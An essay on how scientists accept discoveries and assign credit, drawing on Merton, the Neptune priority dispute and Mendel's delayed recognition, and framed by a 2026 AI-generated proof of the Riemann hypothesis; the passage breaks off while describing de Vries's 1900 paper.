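# Whether scientists accept discoveries made by AI, and how credit shapes the judgement

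## How scientists accept a result and assign credit

When a scientist reports a new result, other scientists decide whether to accept it and whom to credit. Accepting a result means treating it as established by using it, teaching it and building on it. Crediting someone means naming them as the source of the result, which until recently was nearly always a person or a group of people. In late 2026, mathematicians met a case that made it harder to assign credit in this way.

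On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, had offered a million dollars for a solution since 2000, but by early December it had not decided who, if anyone, should get the money. Euronews credited AI in its headline, *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem* (2026). The institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) named Alpöge as the person who announced a proof but did not say who found it. The institute pointed to its prize rules, which cover how credit is assigned, and added that mathematicians had yet to reach a "rigorous human understanding" of the result.

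### Four judgements

Arguments over such a case are usually about several questions at once: whether the result is correct, whether it is new, whether it matters, and who deserves credit for it. An invented example separates these questions. Ines, a doctoral student, runs a program written by her colleague Tom on forty years of tide records from one estuary. The program returns a short formula that predicts the height of high water to within a centimetre.

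Whether the formula is correct, new or important, and who deserves credit for it, are separate questions. Ines can test whether it is correct by waiting a month and comparing it with the tides, without knowing who else has published it. To find out whether it is new, she has to search the library, where she may find that a harbour master printed the same formula in 1931. Earlier publication would not affect its accuracy. Its importance depends on what other people can do with it. It may not matter if no ship uses the estuary, but it would matter a good deal if it also held for every other estuary in Europe. Ines chose the records, Tom wrote the program, the program picked the terms and the harbour master may have found the formula first, so people could argue over credit before anyone had tested it. If it failed, somebody would still have to take responsibility for the mistake.

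A discovery can come first and still have little influence. The 4gravitons blog post *Lack of Recognition Is a Symptom, Not a Cause* (2024) gives the example of Erik the Red, who may have reached the New World long before Columbus, though historians speak of a Columbian Exchange of plants and animals and not a "Red Exchange". The blogger concludes that being first means nothing if the discovery does not change how other people do science. That may be sound advice, but it does not describe scientists, who have fought for centuries over priority, the standing that comes from simply having been first.

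### Why scientists fight over priority

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the standard explanation of quarrels over priority in 1957. He noticed that bystanders with nothing to gain often joined in with real indignation, which vanity would not explain, and concluded that the combatants were defending a rule of their profession. Science rewards originality above all, but it also requires researchers to publish, which means giving the result away. The discoverer keeps only the acknowledgement of having been its source. Thirty years later, in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*, Merton described the seeming paradox that scientists establish private property by giving its substance to everyone else. The priority rule, the custom of giving all or nearly all the credit to whoever came first, distributes this property very unequally, and economists and philosophers have since modelled the rule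 as an incentive.

Credit matters to a scientist's career because it leads to recognition. *The reward system of science* traces to Merton the idea that science has an elaborate system of rewards, both symbolic and material, for those who live up to its norms. These rewards include citations, prizes, posts and having a theorem named after oneself.

Scientists also learn that they ought to be modest, and the two demands conflict. In a later paper, *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) offered a rule of thumb for reading biographies. If the biographer says that the subject cared little for priority, the subject will probably be fighting over it a few pages later. Harvey Cushing called the surgeon W. S. Halsted indifferent to priority, and about twenty pages later there is a letter in which Halsted claims to have anticipated a rival's work on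 cocaine anaesthesia by five or six years. The neurologist Charcot's biographer quotes a eulogy with the same praise, and about thirty pages later describes Charcot insisting that he was the first to recognise a form of goitre.

These are selected cases, and Merton gave no count of the biographies that break his rule. He did cite a survey in which eminent American scientists named rivalry as their most frequent motive after curiosity. He also attributed some bad habits to rivalry, including secrecy early in a project and hasty publication to claim priority. He thought these habits were normal responses to a badly integrated institution. That explanation is more forgiving than vanity and probably more useful, since people can change an institution's rules.

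### Multiple discovery

Priority disputes arise when two or more people claim the same discovery, which happens often. In 1922 the sociologists William F. Ogburn and Dorothy S. Thomas listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. People usually infer from such cases that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough people are looking at the problem. Merton went further in 1961, in a passage that *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces. He argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" and that the discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

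That bold claim is hard to test, because when a discovery has only one known author, it is always possible to say that others would have made it had they not been forestalled. Merton himself qualified the word "inevitable". Historians know who solved a problem but seldom know how many others tried and failed, so they cannot say how many researchers it takes to make a solution likely. For that reason he distrusted funders who wanted to cut "wasteful duplication". A second team may add nothing on a routine problem, but cutting several teams to one on a deep problem may mean that nobody solves it for a generation.

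Merton also defended duplicate discoveries because he thought they made a science more likely to absorb a result. He saw this social process as separate from the experience of finding something, since a discovery often doesn't enter science as soon as somebody makes it. A result may appear in print unnoticed, and colleagues take it up only when someone finds it again years later. Duplicate discoveries also help to confirm that a result is true, though independent workers have sometimes arrived at the same error.

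### Fame and names

When two people have an equal claim, the more famous one tends to get the credit. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. His main evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the early 1960s. The laureates repeatedly said that eminent scientists got too much credit and unknown ones too little, and Merton found them credible because they were describing a bias in their own favour.

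A fair test needs contributions of equal worth, which are hard to find, but joint work comes close. The population geneticist R. C. Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby published two papers back to back in one journal issue, the first on a method and the second on its results in natural populations. By their own account they shared all the work, and they alternated the order of their names. Other scientists cited the first paper, which listed Hubby first, about 310 times, and the second, which listed Lewontin first, about 525 times. Lewontin was already well known to the geneticists who read the papers, and the two men blamed the Matthew effect. It may well have played a part, but readers may also cite findings more than methods, and one pair of papers is not enough to distinguish these explanations. Experiments that change only the author's name on a paper are a better test.

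A scientist's reputation can also affect whether others think the work is any good. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane said that his student S. K. Roy deserved about 95 per cent of the credit for a set of experiments on rice. Because Roy had no doctorate, Haldane expected others to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it." They would be using the missing degree to judge both the quality of the work and who had done it.

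Merton himself admitted in 1973 that he had drawn so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews for his original paper on the Matthew effect that she should have been listed as a co-author.

Naming a discovery after someone is an especially durable form of recognition, but the name is an unreliable guide to who came first. In 1980 the statistician Stephen Stigler proposed, half in jest, that no scientific discovery is named after its original discoverer. He credited the idea to Merton, which makes Stigler's law an example of itself. Taken literally, the law is too strong. Roldán-Casas (2021), in *¿Se verifica la ley de Stigler?*, traced the history of six well-known names in statistics and found that the law held for three. Abraham de Moivre, for example, found both the normal distribution, often called Gaussian, and the Poisson distribution before Gauss and Poisson did. Six cases are too few to estimate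 how often the law holds.

Such counts are difficult because calling a discovery misnamed requires knowing who the right person was. Hubble's law, which relates a galaxy's distance to the redshift of its light, is a stock example because Georges Lemaître derived it two years before Edwin Hubble. *The Change Driver Account of Scientific Discovery*, a paper in the philosophy of science, instead credits Slipher, Hubble and Humason with the relation itself, and Lemaître with reading it as a sign that the universe is expanding. The disagreement is over what was discovered, not over the dates.

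### Discovery as an event and discovery as a verdict

Many philosophers have treated a discovery as something that happens in one person's mind. Larry Laudan equated it with the "eureka moment", when a new idea first occurs to someone. Noretta Koertge held that the discoverer is the first person to hold a true proposition for good reasons. If they are right, every discovery has a date and a discoverer, and a historian could identify both from sufficiently detailed notebooks.

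The historian Schaffer (1986), in *Scientific Discoveries and the End of Natural Philosophy*, examined who discovered Uranus. On the night of 13 March 1781 William Herschel noted a curious object, either a nebulous star or perhaps a comet, and the next morning he wrote that he had discovered a comet. If seeing the object was enough, others had a better claim. Lemonnier, for example, had recorded it six times in January 1769 and taken it for a star. If the discoverer had to know that it was a planet, Herschel doesn't qualify, because he called it a comet until the spring of 1782. Nevil Maskelyne used the word "planet" as early as April 1781, but in November he was still unsure what the object was. No general rule identifies Herschel as the discoverer; astronomers chose him afterwards and called what he had done a discovery.

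It is hard to say who discovered oxygen, or when. Joseph Priestley made the gas but explained it with a theory of combustion that chemists later dropped. Antoine Lavoisier presented his own experiments in April 1775 and described the gas as "the air itself entire", but in February 1776 he still identified it in his notebook as Priestley's. It was 1783 before he published an account that dated his discovery to the spring of 1775. According to the summary in *Scientific Discovery*, the historian Thomas Kuhn gave up on an exact date and would say only that the discovery happened between 1774 and 1777. Koertge later proposed asking who discovered *that* something is so. On this approach, Priestley discovered that heating a mercury compound gives off a gas which supports burning, and Lavoisier discovered that the compound decomposes and releases the gas. Schaffer replied that the men kept revising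 their own accounts, and that chemists of the day disagreed over the tests such claims rely on.

In 1981, the sociologist Augustine Brannigan worked out what is now called the attributional view, that an event becomes "the discovery" when a community later agrees to call it that. According to Lynch and Coulter, in *Discovery and discovering work in the sciences*, Brannigan listed four things that scientists look for before they agree. The event must have been possible, it must have been a motivated achievement, its content must be true or valid, and no one can have announced it before. A "motivated" achievement can involve luck, as long as the researchers can give a credible account of what they found.

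The last condition counts most against the eureka view. Two teams could carry out the same experiment in the same way and with the same excitement, neither aware of the other. The team that announced first would have made a discovery and the other a replication, but the second team could not have known which it had made from anything that happened in its own laboratory. Brannigan applied the point to computers in 1989, arguing that a program that arrives at an established result has only replicated it. Lynch and Coulter add that a human community still has to ratify even a novel "discovery" by a machine-learning program.

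The attributional view also complicates lists of multiple discoveries. Ogburn and Thomas had to decide that two people had found the *same* thing, which is also a later judgement. Several eighteenth-century investigators have a claim to the law that electric force weakens with the square of the distance, but Schaffer argues that they meant different things by "force" and that their results look identical only in hindsight, after Poisson's work in the following century.

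This view is persuasive on novelty and ownership, where the Uranus case is hard to rebut, but it is weaker on correctness. Herschel reported that his comet was coming closer when the object was moving away and was already farther off than Saturn, and no agreement among astronomers could have changed that. Lynch and Coulter borrow a useful comparison from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in which "discover" works like "win". Running is something a runner does, but winning also takes other runners and a way of judging the race. Similarly, a discovery can depend partly on other scientists' judgement while the work they are judging remains real.

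### What credit buys

Merton saw recognition mainly as a reward. Bruno Latour spent two years observing a laboratory at the Salk Institute in California, and in *Laboratory Life* (1979) he and Steve Woolgar wrote that the scientists there seemed to care less about the reward than about what they could do with it. A group publishes a paper, and colleagues who find it reliable credit the group. That standing helps it win grants and posts. The money pays for the instruments and staff that produce data, and the group turns the data into arguments and the arguments into the next paper. No single stage is the goal, and Latour and Woolgar compared the scientists to investors who want their capital to keep turning over.

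The cycle explains better than a pure reward theory why scientists care so much whether a rival's result is right. They may want to spend a year building on it. The cycle also provides a mechanism for the Matthew effect, because a group that starts with more standing gets more equipment from each turn.

### Language models and proof checkers

A language model is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text. It can write, reason and produce computer code or mathematical proofs. An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It can run programs, look up papers, read the results and try again, sometimes together with other agents. After a long run, it may be hard to tell which ideas came from the person who set the task, which from earlier publications and which from the model, unless somebody kept a record.

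In formal verification, a computer program checks every step of a proof. Proofs in journals leave out steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a formal proof must include every step. Lean is a programming language and proof checker designed for this. The author writes the definitions, the statement and the proof in Lean, and a small core program accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules. The program applies the same test whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, so nobody has to trust the author.

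Lean checks that a proof establishes exactly what the author typed, so readers still have to trust that the typed statement matches the question people had in mind. For example, subtracting 1 from a number and then adding 1 ordinarily gives back the number. In Lean, this fails for 0 if the author has declared the number to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 minus 1 is 0, and adding 1 gives 1. An author who overlooks such a convention can prove an easier theorem than the intended one, or a different theorem. Only a person who knows the subject can compare the formal statement with the original question. This may be quick for a famous problem with a short statement, but it takes longer when the statement rests on long chains of new definitions.

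A proof can be verified without anyone understanding it. Alpöge posted his on his personal website in a formal language, without writing a conventional paper, and the headline of TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) called it unreadable to humans. A mathematician can be certain that such a theorem is true without knowing why, or which of the proof's methods would work elsewhere. The Clay Mathematics Institute considers this a reason to wait. Its prize rules date from a time when proof checkers could do much less, but it holds that their principles remain valid, and that these concern both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding. It expects that understanding to be hard to reach.

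## The dispute over who discovered Neptune

Astronomers accepted Neptune's existence within days of first seeing it in September 1846, but argued for much longer about who had discovered it. Two mathematicians had separately calculated where an unseen planet should be, but only one had published his calculations. Two observers in Berlin then found the planet, and a professor in Cambridge learned that he had recorded it weeks earlier without realizing it.

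### The irregular motion of Uranus

After Herschel found Uranus in 1781, astronomers traced 17 earlier records in which observers had taken it for a star. They could not find one orbit that fitted both the old and new positions. *The contrivance of Neptune* (Krajnović, 2016) recounts that the gap between the planet's predicted and observed positions almost disappeared around 1830 but was larger than ever by the 1840s. To explain this, astronomers considered careless old observations, a collision with a comet, a resisting medium in space, a massive moon and a failure of Newton's law of gravity at great distances. The remaining possibility was an unknown planet farther out.

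In 1834 George Airy, who soon became Astronomer Royal and head of the Greenwich observatory, wrote that nobody could locate such a planet until Uranus had completed several more revolutions, each taking 84 years.

The calculation was difficult because astronomers knew how to work out a known planet's effect on its neighbours, but not how to work out an unknown planet from its effect. A heavy planet far away can disturb Uranus in much the same way as a lighter one nearby, so the data alone did not determine the distance. Both mathematicians started from the Titius–Bode rule, a numerical pattern in the spacing of the planets, which put the next planet at about 38 astronomical units (AU), about twice as far out as Uranus. One AU is the Earth's mean distance from the Sun. They then adjusted the planet's mass and orbit to make the remaining errors in the position of Uranus as small as possible.

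### Two predictions and two searches

John Couch Adams, a young Cambridge mathematician, began first. *Selected Excerpts of Correspondence, Concerning the Discovery of Neptune*, a collection of letters hosted by the history of science journal DIO, records his progress. In September 1845 James Challis, the director of the Cambridge Observatory, told Airy that Adams had completed his calculations. Adams called at Greenwich in October, missed Airy and left a note of his results. Airy wrote back on 5 November to ask whether the planet would also explain errors in the tabulated distance of Uranus from the Sun. Adams did not reply or publish his results.

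Urbain Le Verrier worked in public, presenting a first memoir on Uranus to the Academy of Sciences in Paris in November 1845. On 1 June 1846 he gave a position for the unseen planet, with a margin of about ten degrees, and on 31 August he gave a full orbit and a mass. According to Laskar (2017), in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*, he also told observers that the planet was well placed in the sky that season and that a good telescope should show it as a small disc rather than a star-like point.

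Airy saw that Le Verrier's June position nearly matched the one Adams had left him. He asked Le Verrier his question about distance, without mentioning Adams, and got a prompt answer. In July he pressed Challis to search. Challis began on 29 July, recording every star in a band of sky so that he could compare nights and see whether anything had moved. Adams drew up a guide for him. DIO shows that the guide closely followed Le Verrier's June memoir, with the same circular orbit, distance and ten-degree margin.

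Challis recorded Neptune on 4 and 12 August. He compared the two nights' records to test his method, but once satisfied that it worked, he stopped at star number 39, before reaching the planet at number 49. He did not have the new Berlin star chart that covered the region, but he owned the neighbouring sheet, and Krajnović notes that during August Neptune was in the area that sheet covered.

Le Verrier could not get French observers to make a serious search, so on 18 September he wrote to Johann Galle, an assistant at the Berlin Observatory. Galle received the letter on 23 September and got his director's permission to look that night. He and a student, Heinrich d'Arrest, first tried to spot a disc and failed. D'Arrest suggested using a star chart. Galle called out the stars he saw through the telescope while d'Arrest checked them against the chart, until d'Arrest exclaimed that one was not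 on it. The next night, that object had moved.

### How close the predictions were

In *Within One Degree*, published in DIO, the historian of astronomy Nicholas Kollerstrom compared the predictions of Neptune's position by converting each into a direction from the Sun on the night the planet was sighted. One degree is about twice the apparent width of the full Moon.

| Prediction | Mean distance of the planet | Error in direction |
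|---|---|---|
| Adams, October 1845 (date disputed) | 38.4 AU | 1°44′ too far east |
| Le Verrier, 1 June 1846 | 38.4 AU | 2°21′ too far west |
| Le Verrier, 31 August 1846 | 36.2 AU | 0°58′ too far west |
| Adams, 2 September 1846, second calculation | 37.3 AU | 2°30′ too far east |
| Adams, 2 September 1846, preferred value | 33.6 AU | about 11° too far west |

Le Verrier put his final error at 52 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). He calculated this using his own value for the planet's distance, which was too large, but that made only a trivial difference to the result.

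The last row of the table shows the effect of a mistaken assumption. Adams had correctly noticed that a smaller orbit would fit the data better, as Neptune's real distance is about 30 AU. But he then assumed that the planet's direction would shift in proportion to the change in distance, which made his prediction wrong by eleven degrees. In October he admitted to Airy that he had reached that conclusion "rather hastily". Between July and September his preferred positions had ranged over about twenty degrees of sky.

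### Four answers to "who discovered it?"

If a discovery is a correct conclusion that someone reaches by good reasoning, Adams has a claim, because he had a result before Le Verrier had announced any position. This is close to Koertge's view, but the strength of the claim depends on which conclusion counts as the discovery. Alexis Bouvard, who compiled the tables of Uranus, had already suggested that an unknown planet was disturbing it. Adams could add the planet's position, but he kept changing his mind about it. Three weeks before the planet was sighted, he favoured the least accurate position he ever sent to Airy.

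François Arago, the secretary of the Paris Academy, would not count private work. On 19 October he told the Academy that the only fair way to write the history of science was to rely on publications with a definite date. Adams had published nothing, so Arago allowed him no place in the story, not even "the slightest allusion". The rule is harsh, and a historian who followed it would have to ignore genuine letters, but there is a good reason for something like it. Publishing a result commits a person to a claim that others can test and hold against him, while a private result can be freely revised or dropped. The London *Guardian* made the same point on 14 October, arguing that Le Verrier's claim came first because he had announced his theory without qualification and staked his reputation on it. Priority claims over unpublished work arose again in the 2026 dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof.

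If discovering a planet means seeing it and recognising what it is, then Galle and d'Arrest discovered Neptune. Until they looked, the planet was a hypothesis that many astronomers doubted. But they looked where Le Verrier had told them to, and Galle considered himself only the person who had found the planet, not a co-discoverer.

Challis tried a weaker version of the observer's claim. He told the *Athenaeum*, a London weekly, that the planet "was secured" at Cambridge, where he had recorded two positions six weeks before anyone else. This treats recording an object as discovering it, even if the observer did not recognize it. By that standard, the French astronomer Lalande discovered Neptune in May 1795, when he recorded it as a star, and Galileo discovered it in the winter of 1612–13, when he drew it. Astronomers did not accept this standard for Neptune, just as they had not accepted it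 for Uranus. Heinrich Schumacher, a German astronomer, complained to Airy that people make such sweeps only to compare them, and that Challis had put his aside without looking.

Koertge suggests asking who discovered *that* something is so, which divides the credit sensibly here. Le Verrier showed that the errors in Uranus's predicted positions pointed to a planet in a particular direction, and Galle and d'Arrest established that a planet was there. Adams reached part of Le Verrier's conclusion independently, but his work did not lead anyone to the planet.

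### The British case for Adams

The public learned of Adams after the sighting. John Herschel, whose father had discovered Uranus, described Adams's work in a letter to the *Athenaeum* of 1 October. On 17 October the same paper published a letter from Challis that dated Adams's results to September 1845 and proposed, with Adams's consent, to call the planet Oceanus. Le Verrier asked Airy why Adams had kept silent since June if he had good reasons to give, and why Adams's friends had waited until somebody had seen the planet. The Paris newspaper *Le National* accused Herschel, Airy and Challis of plotting to steal the discovery, in an article that Arago disowned.

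Airy's position was awkward. On 14 October he wrote to Le Verrier, calling him "beyond doubt, the real predictor of the planet's place". The same day he told Adams that he meant to write a history of the English work, partly because "it would do justice to England". He read this account to the Royal Astronomical Society on 13 November. It presented a sequence of letters and relied heavily on the coincidence that Adams and Le Verrier had independently arrived at positions within one degree of each other.

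Airy found that Adams's and Le Verrier's predictions agreed to within one degree because he made an error in comparing them. Adams gave a mean longitude, which is the position of an imaginary planet moving at constant speed. In an elliptical orbit the real planet runs ahead of this position or falls behind it, so an observer needs the true longitude. Le Verrier's June orbit was circular, which makes the two longitudes the same. Kollerstrom found that the predictions differ by about four degrees once Adams's figure is converted to a true longitude. Both were still accurate enough to be useful.

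Airy also edited his evidence. In DIO's *The Retrospective Construction of History*, Kollerstrom compares the letter that Airy sent Challis on 9 July with the version he read to the Society. Airy had originally written of "a possible shadow of reason" for suspecting a planet, but he removed the words "a possible shadow of". In the same account, he said he had told the board overseeing Greenwich of the "extreme probability" of finding the planet on 29 June, but the minutes of that meeting do not mention it. He also left out the preferred position in Adams's September letter, which was eleven degrees out.

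Letters written before the sighting are evidence that the British did not invent Adams's work afterwards. Challis's letter of introduction and Airy's reply to the note Adams left at Greenwich are from 1845. On 25 June 1846, three months before the sighting, Airy wrote to the Cambridge scholar William Whewell about two remarkable calculations, one by Adams and one by Le Verrier, and said that Adams's had reached him first. The quality of Adams's early prediction is more doubtful. DIO reports that his calculation of 18 September 1845 lacked the orbit's eccentricity (how stretched it is), which he would have needed to say where to point a telescope. According to Krajnović, somebody other than Adams wrote the vague date "October 1845" on the Greenwich note.

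### The missing file

Airy's version lasted for more than a century. DIO's *They Told The Story* lists the main British accounts. Five astronomers wrote those dating from 1896 to 1947, and all five had studied at Cambridge and served as president of the Royal Astronomical Society. One of them, Herbert Turner, quoted the letters in 1904 with Airy's cuts.

Airy had collected the original correspondence in a file at Greenwich, but staff told historians who asked for it that it was missing. The astronomer Olin Eggen, who had worked at Greenwich in the 1960s, had taken it to Australia and then to Chile. He was still denying this in 1996, and colleagues found the file among his possessions after he died in 1998. At about the same time, St John's College, Cambridge, finished indexing Adams's own papers, which had sat in unsorted boxes for decades.

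William Sheehan, Nicholas Kollerstrom and Craig Waff used the new documents in Scientific American's *The Case of the Pilfered Planet* (2004). They concluded that Adams did interesting calculations but "deserves no credit for the discovery", according to the article's accompanying summary, *Overview/Neptune Discovery*. The documents did confirm parts of the traditional story, including Adams's failed attempts to see Airy. Kollerstrom thought that Adams deserved some recognition for his mathematics but received far more than he was due, according to Sky & Telescope's *Secret Documents Rewrite the Discovery of Neptune*. Linda Hall Library's *John Couch Adams* also praises Adams's skill and denies that he was a co-discoverer.

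The revised verdict is sound if credit for a discovery requires helping to bring it about. It is less informative about Adams's ability, and the documents do not show that he copied Le Verrier's theory. Adams never claimed as much credit as his supporters wanted for him. In November 1846 he told the Royal Astronomical Society that Le Verrier had published first and that Le Verrier's work had led to the sighting.

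### Peirce's "happy accident"

A more radical objection from the United States threatened Le Verrier's claim as well. Sears Cook Walker of the US Naval Observatory found Lalande's 1795 record of Neptune, which gave him half a century of motion from which to calculate the orbit. He found that it was nearly circular, at about 30 AU, with a period of 166 years. Le Verrier had predicted a distance of 36 AU, a clearly elongated orbit, a period of 217 years and roughly twice the real mass. He had also said that the distance must lie between 35.04 and 37.90 AU, and the real planet was well outside that range.

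In March 1847 the Harvard mathematician Benjamin Peirce told the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that Neptune was not the planet to which the mathematics had directed the telescope, and that Galle's discovery "must be regarded as a happy accident" (quoted in Kent, 2011, *The curious aftermath of Neptune's discovery*). Peirce accepted that Neptune could explain the motion of Uranus if someone redid the calculation with a more accurate distance for the planet. But he objected that Le Verrier had solved a different problem, and that the planet he predicted happened to lie in the same direction as Neptune in 1846.

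Peirce had a technical argument for this. A planet about 35.3 AU from the Sun would complete two orbits in the time Uranus took to complete five. Its pulls on Uranus would build up because they repeated regularly, and the behaviour of the equations would change abruptly at that distance. Peirce concluded that results for planets beyond this distance could not be applied to planets inside it, such as Neptune.

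Many of the first responses were about reputation. Edward Everett, the president of Harvard, asked Peirce to suppress the announcement because it was so improbable, and Peirce replied that an error in his calculations was even more improbable. The German mathematician Carl Jacobi called the announcement a "monstrous assertion" that harmed astronomy. Carl Friedrich Gauss thought well of the American work, and Airy conceded that Peirce had shown Le Verrier's orbit to be wrong.

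Le Verrier gave a better answer in 1848, when the French physicist Jacques Babinet renewed the criticism. Le Verrier said that Neptune had noticeably disturbed Uranus only between 1812 and 1842, so the data could show where Neptune had been in those years but not where it would be long afterwards. The data also fixed Neptune's direction much better than its distance. Le Verrier had placed the planet too far away, but he had also made it too heavy, and the two errors largely cancelled. Despite these errors, his orbit gave Neptune's direction to within seven and a half degrees over 80 years.

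Later work supports him. In 1946 the French astronomer André Danjon drew the orbits and showed that both predicted planets came close to the real one during the years that mattered. They were near the inner end of their stretched orbits, so in 1846 Le Verrier's predicted planet was about 33 AU from the Sun rather than 36. Lai and colleagues reworked the problem in 1990 and explained why such different orbits could fit. Much of the effect of Neptune's pull looks like a small error in the orbit calculated for Uranus. By their account, the pull alone would shift Uranus by more than 500 arcseconds (an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute), but most of the shift cancelled out, leaving astronomers only 50 to 100 to work with.

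Another test is to repeat the calculation more accurately. Kollerstrom reports that a doctoral student named Baghdady did so in 1980 and reduced the error in direction from 52 arcminutes to 16. If the prediction had been a lucky guess, better arithmetic would not be expected to improve it. A blind guess would also land within one degree of the planet only about once in 180 tries. Peirce was therefore wrong to call the discovery an accident, though he was right about the orbit and right that Le Verrier had claimed too much precision. Le Verrier was lucky that observers looked while his prediction still held. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019), a review of the evidence for another unseen planet, treats the Neptune predictions as the "gold standard" for this kind of work, even though their distances were wrong.

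### Quick acceptance and slow credit

The planet's existence was easy to confirm, because anyone with a good telescope could look. Galle wrote to Le Verrier on 25 September that the planet really existed, *The Times* carried the news on 1 October, and William Lassell in England found a moon of the planet on 10 October. Even Peirce and Babinet disputed only whether it was the planet that the calculations had predicted.

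Credit took much longer to settle, and people's judgements depended on who had published, which documents they could read and which country they wanted to defend. Some of the loudest were bystanders, whose indignation Merton later tried to explain. Arago vowed always to call the planet "Le Verrier", citing "a legitimate feeling of nationality". Herschel publicly conceded that the prize was Le Verrier's "by all the rules of fair adjudication". But a pencil note on a letter to Whewell of December 1846 (catalogued by the Royal Society as *Copy letter, from Sir John Herschel to William Whewell, dated at Collingwood*) calls Adams the first theoretical discoverer and blames Airy for the loss of one of the brightest stars in Britain's scientific fame to France. The English astronomer John Russell Hind did not side with his country. He thought that the French would like the name "Oceanus" about as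 much as "Wellington", and that only they had a right to name the planet.

Astronomers settled on the name Neptune, which honoured none of them. Le Verrier had suggested it at the start, before Arago's pledge confused matters, and *The Naming of Neptune* (Kollerstrom, 2009) describes how Airy urged him to return to it in February 1847. The Royal Society gave its Copley Medal to Le Verrier in 1846 and to Adams in 1848. The Royal Astronomical Society could not agree on a winner in 1847 and gave no gold medal. The following year it suspended its rules and gave out 13 testimonials, including one each to Le Verrier and Adams.

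D'Arrest had no national faction supporting him and waited longest for credit. The director of the Berlin Observatory left him out of the official announcement and later regretted it. When d'Arrest won the Royal Astronomical Society's gold medal in 1875 for his work on nebulae, the society's president, John Couch Adams, gave the address and did not mention d'Arrest's part in finding Neptune. Galle described d'Arrest's role in print two years later, after d'Arrest had died. A century later, astronomers named Neptune's main rings after Galle, Le Verrier and Adams, but not d'Arrest.

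## Mendel's delayed recognition

Astronomers accepted Neptune within days but argued over the credit for years. The opposite happened with Gregor Mendel's experiments on peas. Biologists made almost no use of his 1866 paper for 34 years. Then, in the spring of 1900, one biologist named a law after Mendel less than a month after a rival had announced the same result.

### The pea experiments

Mendel was a monk and schoolteacher in Brünn, in the Austrian Empire (now Brno, Czech Republic). From 1856 to 1863 he crossed varieties of garden pea that differed in clear-cut traits, such as yellow or green seeds and tall or short stems. Olby (1997), in *Mendel, Mendelism and Genetics*, puts the number of plants at about 10,000. Mendel first spent two years checking that each variety bred true, meaning its offspring always resembled it.

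When Mendel crossed yellow-seeded peas with green-seeded ones, every hybrid seed was yellow. He then let the hybrids fertilise themselves, and green seeds reappeared, about one for every three yellow. The green seeds and a third of the yellow ones bred true from then on, while the other two-thirds of the yellow ones again gave yellow and green in a ratio of three to one. Mendel called the trait that showed in the hybrid dominant and the one that disappeared recessive.

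Mendel explained the ratio by proposing that each pollen cell or egg cell of a hybrid carries only one of the two traits, that both kinds are equally common, and that they meet at random. There are four equally likely pairings: yellow with yellow, yellow with green, green with yellow, and green with green. Three of them include yellow, so three seeds in four look yellow, but only one of those three has no green to pass on. He also found that each pair of traits behaved independently of the others, so he could predict more complicated crosses by multiplying. Peas that differ in *n* traits can produce 2ⁿ combinations that breed true, or 128 for the seven traits he studied.

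### Readers before 1900

Mendel described the work in two lectures to the local natural science society in early 1865, and the society printed it the following year as "Experiments on Plant Hybrids". *The Reification of Mendel* (Brannigan, 1979) quotes a Brünn newspaper that reported the listeners' "enthusiastic interest", although in the popular story they didn't understand a word. Mendel, however, recalled "divided opinion" in a letter translated in *The Birth of Genetics* (Mendel, De Vries and colleagues, 1950), and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried to repeat the experiments.

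The society mailed its proceedings to more than a hundred addresses abroad, including the Royal Society in London. According to *Mendelian controversies*, other authors cited Mendel's paper at least 15 times before 1900. Brannigan went through the citations he could find. The botanist Hermann Hoffmann cited Mendel in 1869 for the tendency of hybrids to revert to the parent species, a tendency breeders already knew about. Wilhelm Focke referred to Mendel repeatedly in an 1881 survey of plant hybrids, but wrote only that Mendel "believed that he found constant numerical proportions". At least three later authors copied the reference from Focke without discussing the work. Charles Darwin owned Focke's book but apparently never read the section on the pea family, since some of the pages in his copy were still uncut.

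One reader, I. Schmalhausen, does seem to have understood the paper. He was a student in St Petersburg who came across it in 1874, after finishing his own research. He grasped the ratios and the idea that traits separate in the germ cells (pollen and eggs), and described them in an appendix to his master's thesis.

### The letters to Nägeli

Mendel also sent the paper to Carl Nägeli, an eminent Swiss botanist who worked on hybrids. Dolgin reports in *The Mendel-Nägeli letters, circa 1866-73* that Nägeli wrote "only empirical and not rational" in the margin of Mendel's first letter. Two months later, Nägeli replied that the experiments were "only a beginning". He objected that Mendel had found a numerical pattern without proving that it had to hold.

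Mendel replied to the criticism by agreeing that the pattern was empirical for one, two and three traits, because he had observed it in those cases. He had extended it to any number of traits by reasoning, which he thought legitimate because his experiments had shown that the traits behaved independently. He also sent packets of labelled seeds and described a test that Nägeli could finish in one summer. Green, angular seeds have only recessive traits, so if Nägeli fertilised plants grown from them with a hybrid's pollen, the colour and shape of the new seeds would show what each pollen grain had carried. Mendel warned that the seeds were old, and that beetles had infested the peas that season and might have mixed the pollen.

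*The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics* calls Nägeli Mendel's "nemesis". It says that Nägeli never repeated Mendel's experiments, and that he seemed to have forgotten their correspondence by the time he published his own theory of heredity in 1884. The two men wrote to each other for seven years, mostly about hawkweeds, Nägeli's speciality. Mendel had already chosen these plants when he first wrote, though some writers blame Nägeli for leading him to them. They were a bad choice because hawkweeds often produce seed without fertilisation, so many of the offspring are copies of the mother. Neither man knew this, and the results appeared to contradict those from peas.

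### Three papers in the spring of 1900

In March 1900 the Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries published a short note in French on the "law of segregation of hybrids". It listed eleven crosses, in plants including campions and clover, in which the recessive trait appeared in 22 to 28 per cent of the hybrids' offspring. De Vries explained this proportion, about one in four, much as Mendel had. He used the words "dominant" and "recessive" but did not mention Mendel.

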